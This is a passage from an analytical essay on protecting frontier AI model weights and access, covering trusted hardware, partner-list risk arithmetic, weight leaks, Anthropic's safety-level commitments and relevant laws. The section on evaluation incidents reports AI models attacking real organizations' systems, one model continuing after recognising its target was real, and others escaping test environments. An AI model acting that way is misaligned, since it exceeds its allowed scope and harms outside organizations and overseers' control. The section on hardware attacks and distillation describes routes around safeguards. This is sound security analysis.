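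Chip makers reply that they never promised to stop such attacks. Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) states that the company still considers physical attacks like these out of scope after the new research. Intel adds that data center owners can use attestation to show which machines are theirs. A key service could then withhold keys from any machine outside a guarded building.

That answer works well against a stranger with a stolen server, but less well against an insider. A forum post, *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, says the TEE.fail attack costs $1,000 and takes 15 minutes, and argues that only data center security prevents it. So confidential computing removes the need to trust cloud staff who administer the machine remotely, but not those who can open the case. The SL5 draft deals with physical access separately, by requiring tamper protection, shielded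 racks and a second person in the most sensitive rooms.

The problem is more serious for the Weight Custody Manifest, because the customer whom the standard is meant to keep away from the weights may own the building and employ its guards. An AI company that sends weights there has to trust the customer not to attempt a physical attack, or find a third party to guard the machines.

### Slower answers and fewer suppliers

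*CloakLM*, citing studies from 2024 and 2025, reports that confidential computing adds a delay of roughly 10 to 20 percent, and says that this is part of the reason most models run without it. Newer chips may shorten the delay. This delay is a real disadvantage for a popular chatbot with many competitors, but it seems minor for a restricted model such as Mythos, whose theft could do far more damage than slow answers.

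Dependence on suppliers is harder to fix. *CloakLM* cites a figure of about 92 percent for Nvidia's share of the accelerator market, and the chip maker controls the keys used to verify its hardware. According to elsiejang1's essay *Confidential Computing for AI Workloads*, Google's own AI chips did not yet support confidential computing in October 2025, and Anthropic was by then spreading its models across several clouds and kinds of chip. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2026) found no standard criterion for building a TEE on an accelerator, so a company with three kinds of chip may need to assess three different designs.

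Using more suppliers does not necessarily make the weights safer. For links between buildings, the SL5 draft requires two encryption devices in series, from different makers, so an attacker has to break both. Accelerators cannot work this way, because each has to decrypt the weights it uses. If a company runs the same model on three makers' chips, an attacker can target the least secure one.

A company can more easily spread control of the key service. Anthropic is exploring arrangements in which other organizations check the approved code and run their own key services. This would limit what a dishonest employee or a single hacked service could do, but a flaw in the chip would still expose the weights.

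### When the request comes from an approved account

Attestation proves to a key service that the right software is running, but not who is sending requests to it. If Anthropic had run every copy of Mythos Preview in a perfect TEE in April, the weights would have stayed secret, but the Discord group could still have used the model.

An intruder on the server could also use the model, because the untrusted part of Anthropic's design can send requests to the loader. Anthropic has considered making the loader require a signature from a safety classifier, a program that screens requests for harmful content. That might stop a request for help with a cyberattack, but it might not stop an unauthorized user's harmless requests, such as the Discord group's reported requests for simple websites.

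The loader could also require a signed permission for each user. This would stop an intruder on the server from inventing users, but someone who stole a customer's login would still receive a valid permission, as would a contractor whom an administrator had given too much access.

Distillation needs only a model's answers, so *AI Security Priorities* calls it an open problem even for secure weight modules. A module could return less information with each answer or look for suspicious patterns of questions, but a patient group could spread its questions across many approved accounts.

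## Contracts, partner lists, commitments and laws

Each of the controls described so far applies a list that somebody has to write, such as the people who may use a restricted model or the software that may receive a decryption key. The word "policy" can mean a rule that software enforces or a written rule that people are expected to follow. A zero-trust system checks its policy on every request, so a contractor who isn't on the list gets an error message. Rules in a contract, a company's safety framework or a statute don't block requests themselves, so a contractor who breaks one still gets an answer from the model and may face legal consequences only months later.

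A policy-level control is a written rule about access that doesn't itself block anyone. Anyone willing to break the rule can get past it without a key or a stolen laptop, so these controls work best on people with a job, a contract or a reputation to lose.

### Partner lists and the arithmetic of large groups

Anthropic limited access to Claude Mythos Preview to a list of partners under Project Glasswing. Anthropic (2026) describes two groups on its Transparency Hub: launch partners, who use the model in their own defensive work, and more than 40 other organizations that build or maintain critical software. The second group may scan its own code and open-source code. Reports that put the total at 40 leave out the launch partners, who bring it above 50.

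Anthropic chose the organizations, but each one has many employees. The security officer David Lindner estimated that thousands of people had access, and Quiroz-Gutierrez quotes his view that each addition to the group made a leak more likely.

Suppose 3,000 people have access, and each has a 0.1 percent chance per year of losing their login or misusing it. If the cases are independent, the chance that nobody does is 0.999 to the power of 3,000, or about 5 percent, so the chance of at least one case in a year is about 95 percent.

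| People with access | 0.01% yearly chance each | 0.1% yearly chance each | 1% yearly chance each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.5% | 4.9% | 39.5% |
| 300 | 3.0% | 25.9% | 95.1% |
| 3,000 | 25.9% | 95.0% | Over 99.9% |

Nobody has measured the yearly chance for a Glasswing partner, and 0.1 percent may well be too low. To keep the combined yearly risk for 3,000 people at 10 percent, each person's chance would have to be about 1 in 28,500. Shortening the list is easier than making people that careful. If 50 organizations had each named six people, the group would have had 300 members and, at 0.1 percent each, a combined yearly risk of about 26 percent.

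The independence assumption matters too. If accounts were lost only through break-ins that exposed all of a partner's accounts at once, and each of 50 partners had a 0.1 percent chance of a break-in, the chance of at least one break-in would be only 5 percent. But a single break-in would expose about 60 accounts.

The events of April fit this model poorly. At 0.1 percent per person, the chance of a case on any particular day is less than 1 percent, yet the Discord group reportedly got in on the first day. The group reportedly used a contractor's access at a company that evaluates Anthropic's models, and nobody has reported that this company was a Glasswing partner. The breach is therefore weak evidence for Lindner's point about large partner lists, although the arithmetic supports him. It suggests that Anthropic's list of invited organizations did not cover everyone whose login would work.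 To estimate its risk, a company should count the accounts its endpoint would accept.

### Checking identities

OpenAI introduced Trusted Access for Cyber in February 2026. Individual security professionals who verify their identity can use OpenAI's models for defensive work that the ordinary safeguards might block. Companies can request access for whole teams. The most permissive models require further vetting.

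Anthropic has a similar Cyber Verification Program for selected models. Its 2025 report on ASL-3, the security and deployment standard discussed below, also describes exemptions from the classifiers that block dangerous answers. To qualify, an organization needs an established relationship with Anthropic, basic security measures and a record of following Anthropic's usage rules. Anthropic continues to monitor exempt customers and can turn the classifiers back on if it suspects misuse.

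An identity check makes it harder for a banned user to return under a new name and gives investigators a person to contact. It reveals little about the user's intentions, and anyone who steals a verified login also gets its verified status. Team access has the same weakness as partner lists, because the AI company knows the employer but the employer decides who joins the team.

A program with thousands of members will almost certainly admit someone who misuses it. OpenAI can accept that if a bad account does limited harm before the company closes it. But a company can't revoke access to weights that someone has already copied, as two early leaks showed.

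### Weights shared under terms

In February 2023, Meta offered the weights of LLaMA to researchers who applied for access and accepted a license that ruled out commercial use. About a week later, a download link appeared on the forum 4chan. Meta sent takedown requests for some copies, but people were already running the model on their own computers. Most of these new users had never accepted the license, so it did not bind them.

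In January 2024, an anonymous user uploaded a capable, unfamiliar model to Hugging Face. Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, explained that an "over-enthusiastic employee" of an early-access customer had leaked a compressed and watermarked copy of an older Mistral model. Mensch suggested that the uploader credit Mistral, but did not demand the model's removal.

Both companies had chosen who received the weights, and their terms forbade passing them on, but one person's breach was enough to end the restriction permanently. The watermark in Mistral's file may have helped the company recognize its model, but did not let it retrieve the copies. A company that gives its weights to 50 customers depends on the least careful employee with access at any of them.

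### When a model is told that it has no internet access

Companies also give AI models written rules in the instructions at the start of a task. In July 2026, after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face incident, Anthropic reviewed 141,006 of its cybersecurity evaluation runs in which a model could have reached the internet. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that a model gained access to real systems or data in six of those runs. Anthropic groups the six runs into three incidents affecting three organizations. All three incidents began in or around a test environment run by its partner Irregular, the security company that helped write the report on confidential computing.

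According to its instructions, each model was in a simulation with no internet access, but the test machines were connected to the internet. Anthropic blames a misunderstanding with Irregular. Neither company noticed the open connection until late July, although the earliest incidents date from April. The two affected organizations that Anthropic had reached had not noticed anything either.

The sentence about internet access described the environment but did not forbid anything, and the instructions did not limit where a model could search for its target. Because the models believed the description, they mistook real companies' systems for part of the exercise. At one point, Claude Mythos 5 reasoned that its plan would be unacceptable on the real internet, then decided it was still in a simulation. A false statement about a boundary can therefore be worse than no statement. Anthropic thinks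 the models would probably have stayed off the internet if the instructions had clearly listed which systems were in and out of scope.

The three models involved reacted differently to signs that their targets were real. In all four of its runs, Claude Opus 4.7 recognized that it was attacking a real system and continued. An unreleased research model reached the same conclusion and stopped. Anthropic warns against ranking the models on so few cases. Still, a written instruction works only if the model understands its situation and chooses to comply, while a closed network connection stops the model either way.

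We can't judge how reliably models stay within limits that nobody enforces from the rate of six runs in 141,006, or about one in 23,500. Anthropic doesn't say how many of the runs had an open connection, or in how many the model had any reason to look for one.

The incidents were also easier to prevent than OpenAI's, because Anthropic's models used a connection that was already open, whereas OpenAI's escaped through previously unknown flaws. Anthropic acknowledges that carefully checking every internet path before the tests and monitoring the logs during them would have helped reveal the problem sooner. It stopped all its cybersecurity evaluations on July 23, the day it found the first suspicious runs, and plans to check its vendors more rigorously. Nolan (2026) reported in September that the company had also paused training of unreleased models for several weeks after incidents that came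 to light in late July.

### What ASL-3 promises

The best-known company commitment on weight security is Anthropic's AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) Security Standard, part of its Responsible Scaling Policy. The 2025 version required the company to be "highly protected against most attackers' attempts at stealing model weights" and listed which attackers this meant.

| Included | Left out |
|---|---|
| Hacktivists, criminal groups and terrorist organizations | About ten non-state groups with state-level resources and the skill to develop new attacks |
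| Corporate espionage teams | |
| State programs that use broad, untargeted methods | State programs that target Anthropic specifically |
| Employees without access to systems that process weights | Employees who have such access or can request it |

The last row leaves out the employees best placed to copy the weights, whom the standard calls "sophisticated insiders". RAND's SL3, despite its similar name, is meant to withstand an insider with real access. Anthropic's two-party control makes theft harder for these employees, but the company does not promise that it will stop them.

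Until May 14, 2025, the policy explicitly excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders," according to its change log (Anthropic, 2026). Anthropic widened the exclusion that day, about a week before it released Claude Opus 4, its first model under ASL-3. The change could be read as weakening the standard just before Anthropic had to meet it, or as an honest correction of a promise the company could not keep. In the change log, Anthropic calls the change a minor revision and doesn't explain the timing.

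Anthropic justified leaving the strongest outside attackers out of the standard by saying that further tests should confirm that the model would not make them much more dangerous. This is plausible for the danger the standard addressed at the time, that a model could help people with basic scientific training make chemical or biological weapons, because states that want such weapons already have experts. It is much less convincing for a model like Mythos, which can find software flaws that an intelligence agency would want to know about.

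The standard also applies to partners' computers, which need "equivalent" controls, such as protection against insider threats and logs of who did what. Anthropic's 2025 report doesn't say who decides whether a partner's controls are equivalent, or how often anyone checks.

### Was Anthropic keeping its promise?

In November 2025, an outside critic charged that Anthropic was probably violating its own policy. The argument had four steps:

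1. The policy promises strong protection against corporate espionage teams and makes no exception for those at Amazon, Google and Microsoft.
2. Claude's weights run in many of these companies' data centers.
3. A senior executive there could give such a team physical access to the machines.
4. A skilled team with physical access could probably extract the weights, since most data centers lack the protections that Anthropic's own work on confidential computing recommends.

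The critic argued that the written promise covered this case and that Anthropic could not honor it. The critic did not allege that anyone had stolen weights, and estimated about a 6 percent chance that any of the three companies would think an attempt worth the risk within a year.

A security executive at Anthropic replied that the company applied ASL-3 to all its deployments, with no exceptions for cloud providers, but could not discuss particular partnerships. Others defending the company argued that the May amendment had put this threat out of scope, because people at a cloud provider with access to the relevant systems count as sophisticated insiders. They also doubted that any cloud provider would risk its business by stealing from a customer. Another participant pointed out that Amazon designs its servers so that no employee can access customers' data, and that an outside security firm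 had reviewed the design.

The critic has the stronger case on the wording. A footnote to the words "internal employees" defines sophisticated insiders, and few readers would take those words to include an executive at Google. One of Anthropic's defenders later said they had understood the term to mean people with authorized access to weights. That reading would bring most cloud executives back into scope. The same defender agreed that the next version should be clearer.

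The technical question is harder to settle. Amazon's design protects better against staff who administer machines remotely than against a team that can open the case with an executive's support. The physical attacks on trusted hardware described in the previous section support the critic's fourth step in general, but they don't show that anyone could have extracted Claude's weights from a particular data center. To judge that, outsiders would need to know how Anthropic's partners had configured their machines, which Anthropic has not published. Even a clearly worded promise to stop named groups of attackers is therefore hard to verify from outside.

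### From promises to goals

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which took effect on July 8, promises less than earlier versions, which committed the company to keeping the risk from its own models acceptable whatever its competitors did. Version 3.4 separates what Anthropic plans to do from what it thinks the whole industry should do. The company will "maintain or improve" its ASL-3 protections. Security roughly at RAND's SL4 appears only in the industry recommendations, for models that could replace scarce weapons experts or automate research in fields such as AI. Anthropic says of these recommendations that it "cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

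The stated reason is that a company that stops to add protections may fall behind less careful ones. This is a serious argument about the pace of development. It is weaker for security, since a competitor's poor security doesn't make Anthropic's weights any safer, but it still has some force because strong security costs money and slows research.

Another recommendation relevant to the cloud dispute is that, at the automated-research level, companies that follow a credible industry-wide safety regime would not need to treat each other as threats to their weights. If regulators adopted this recommendation, their rules could deliberately exclude the critic's espionage scenario.

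For security, Anthropic now relies more on goals that it publishes and grades itself on. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the research organization GovAI, notes that the company says missing these goals would "reflect poorly" on it. This penalty is mild, but it may matter to a company that recruits on its reputation for safety.

*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), written by Anthropic's chief executive in November 2026, proposes five principles for US law, including risk assessments, outside testing and evaluators who work inside AI companies. *Dario Amodei outlines AI policy suggestions, Anthropic’s internal safety efforts* (Deutscher, 2026) reports that the auditors would use simulated cyberattacks to test how well companies protect their weights. Such tests would be a big improvement on written descriptions because they can reveal a forgotten exception that nobody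 wrote down.

Anthropic is also replacing some outside software with its own code to make its weights harder to steal. This should reduce the risk of an attack like the one on LiteLLM's users, although the new code will have its own flaws and fewer outsiders will look for them.

The essay also announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining, the first and longest stage of training, for its next model. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes a passage that gives a delay of at least six weeks, from November to January, mainly to improve weight security and the model's alignment. *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson, 2026) describes this as a delayed release, but Anthropic paused releases separately, to improve its filters against misuse. A reader of StanislavKrym's post asked whether the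 company might have reached a natural gap between training runs. Outsiders can't easily rule that out, but the public January date will make it easier for them to ask what improved.

Anthropic has already given outside evaluators, including METR, what Amodei calls "employee-like access". This access lets evaluators check claims that outsiders have had to take on trust. It also creates more accounts that an attacker could steal, so evaluators need the same narrow permissions as employees. METR's use of separate credentials for public and sensitive models limited its losses in March and is a good example to follow.

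### What the law requires

Unlike company commitments, laws remain binding when a company finds them inconvenient. But the rules most relevant to model weights still leave companies a lot of freedom.

| Rule | Status | What it asks for | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Law | An "adequate level" of cybersecurity for the most capable general-purpose models and their physical infrastructure | Up to 3 percent of worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher |
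| EU Code of Practice | Voluntary way to show compliance with the Act | A stated security goal that covers insiders and non-state outsiders, with measures to meet it | None of its own, but the duties in the Act still apply |
| California's SB 53 | Law | A published framework that covers the security of unreleased weights, which the company must follow | Up to $1 million per violation |
| White House accord | Voluntary | Steps similar to placing outside evaluators inside AI companies | None in law |

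"Adequate" is vague, so the Code of Practice supplies most of the detail. It calls for companies to keep a register of everywhere they store weights, encrypt the weights and limit who can access them. It suggests confidential computing where appropriate, and companies may use other measures that achieve the same aims. The Code's security goal covers insiders, including those with access to weights, whom ASL-3 excludes. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI signed the Code. Meta refused, but the Act still applies to it.

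Under SB 53, in force since January 2026, a large developer writes its own framework, and the state can penalize the company for breaking it. This makes the company's promises legally binding, but also gives it a reason to promise little. Anthropic keeps a separate Frontier Compliance Framework for SB 53 and calls its Responsible Scaling Policy voluntary, so breaking a promise that appears only in that policy may have no consequence under this law. The maximum penalty for one violation is about 1.3 percent of the $78 million that GPT-4 reportedly cost to train.

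Reporting is another weak point, because SB 53 requires a company to report unauthorized access to its weights as a critical safety incident only if the access results in death or bodily injury. The EU Code is stricter. Under it, signatories should send an initial report within five days of learning of a serious cybersecurity breach, including the theft of weights. Neither the Act's security duty nor SB 53's provision on weights was written mainly for cases like the Discord group's, in which outsiders used an endpoint and took no weights.

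Governments can also decide who may use a model. In June 2026, the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals from its two newest frontier models, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI*. An API key does not show its user's nationality, and a single corporate key may serve employees from many countries. A company that can't check nationality must either block more people than such an order names or risk violating it.

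The September 2026 White House Accord on Super Intelligence relies on outside scrutiny instead of penalties. According to Amodei, it advocated industry-wide steps similar to Anthropic's use of evaluators who work inside the company. The effect of such scrutiny on weight security will depend on whether the evaluators can test the systems or only read documents about them.

Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* supports state laws that make companies publish their safety practices, but argues that transparency alone is no longer enough. Anthropic's *Frontier Model Security* suggested in 2023 that voluntary security measures might later become mandatory.

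### Why companies still need written rules

None of the rules above would have stopped the Discord group or closed the open connection in Irregular's test environment. Companies still need written rules as well as software, because the rules often determine whether anyone builds the software.

Security competes with research for staff and computing power. ASL-3 called for roughly 5 to 10 percent of employees to work on security, a target that Anthropic only just met. We can't tell how many security staff it would have hired without the target, but a security chief can cite a published figure in a budget meeting, and outsiders can ask about it the following year.

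Contracts and laws can also determine who pays for a failure. A contract can make a vendor responsible for losses from a stolen login, which gives the vendor a reason to fix its weak points. Negligence law gives companies a similar reason to protect the public. *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Amodei's view that following AI regulations should not shield companies from liability when they fail to take reasonable care. If compliance did shield them, a company that met a vague legal standard could have little reason to do more.

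Deterrence is harder to measure. An employee at a Glasswing partner who shares a login risks their career, while an anonymous forum member risks much less. But the Discord group reportedly avoided hacking tasks because it feared drawing attention. If that account is true, fear of being caught limited what the group did with the model after the access controls failed.

Contracts also make it easier to withdraw access. An administrator can cancel a key in seconds, but a customer who has built a product on the model may sue. Terms that allow immediate suspension on suspicion of misuse let the company cut off access before it investigates. If the weights are on a customer's own machines, the contract may be the only basis for demanding that the customer delete them.

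The strongest reason for written rules is that a developer can't configure another company's computers. According to its Transparency Hub, Anthropic requires vendors that host its data or infrastructure to keep a documented security program, undergo independent audits and hold recognized certifications. Suppliers must apply equivalent standards to their own suppliers. On the same page, Anthropic says it protects models in external testing with "explicit per-user access validation", the kind of check that seems to have been missing in April. It doesn't say there when it introduced this check or whether the check covers each model separately.

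Certifications and annual audits would probably not have caught the open connection at Irregular, which resulted from a misunderstanding about one setup. A more useful contract would require the vendor to show, before each evaluation, that a test machine cannot reach the internet and that an account outside the approved list cannot reach the model. It could also let the developer run both tests itself without warning.
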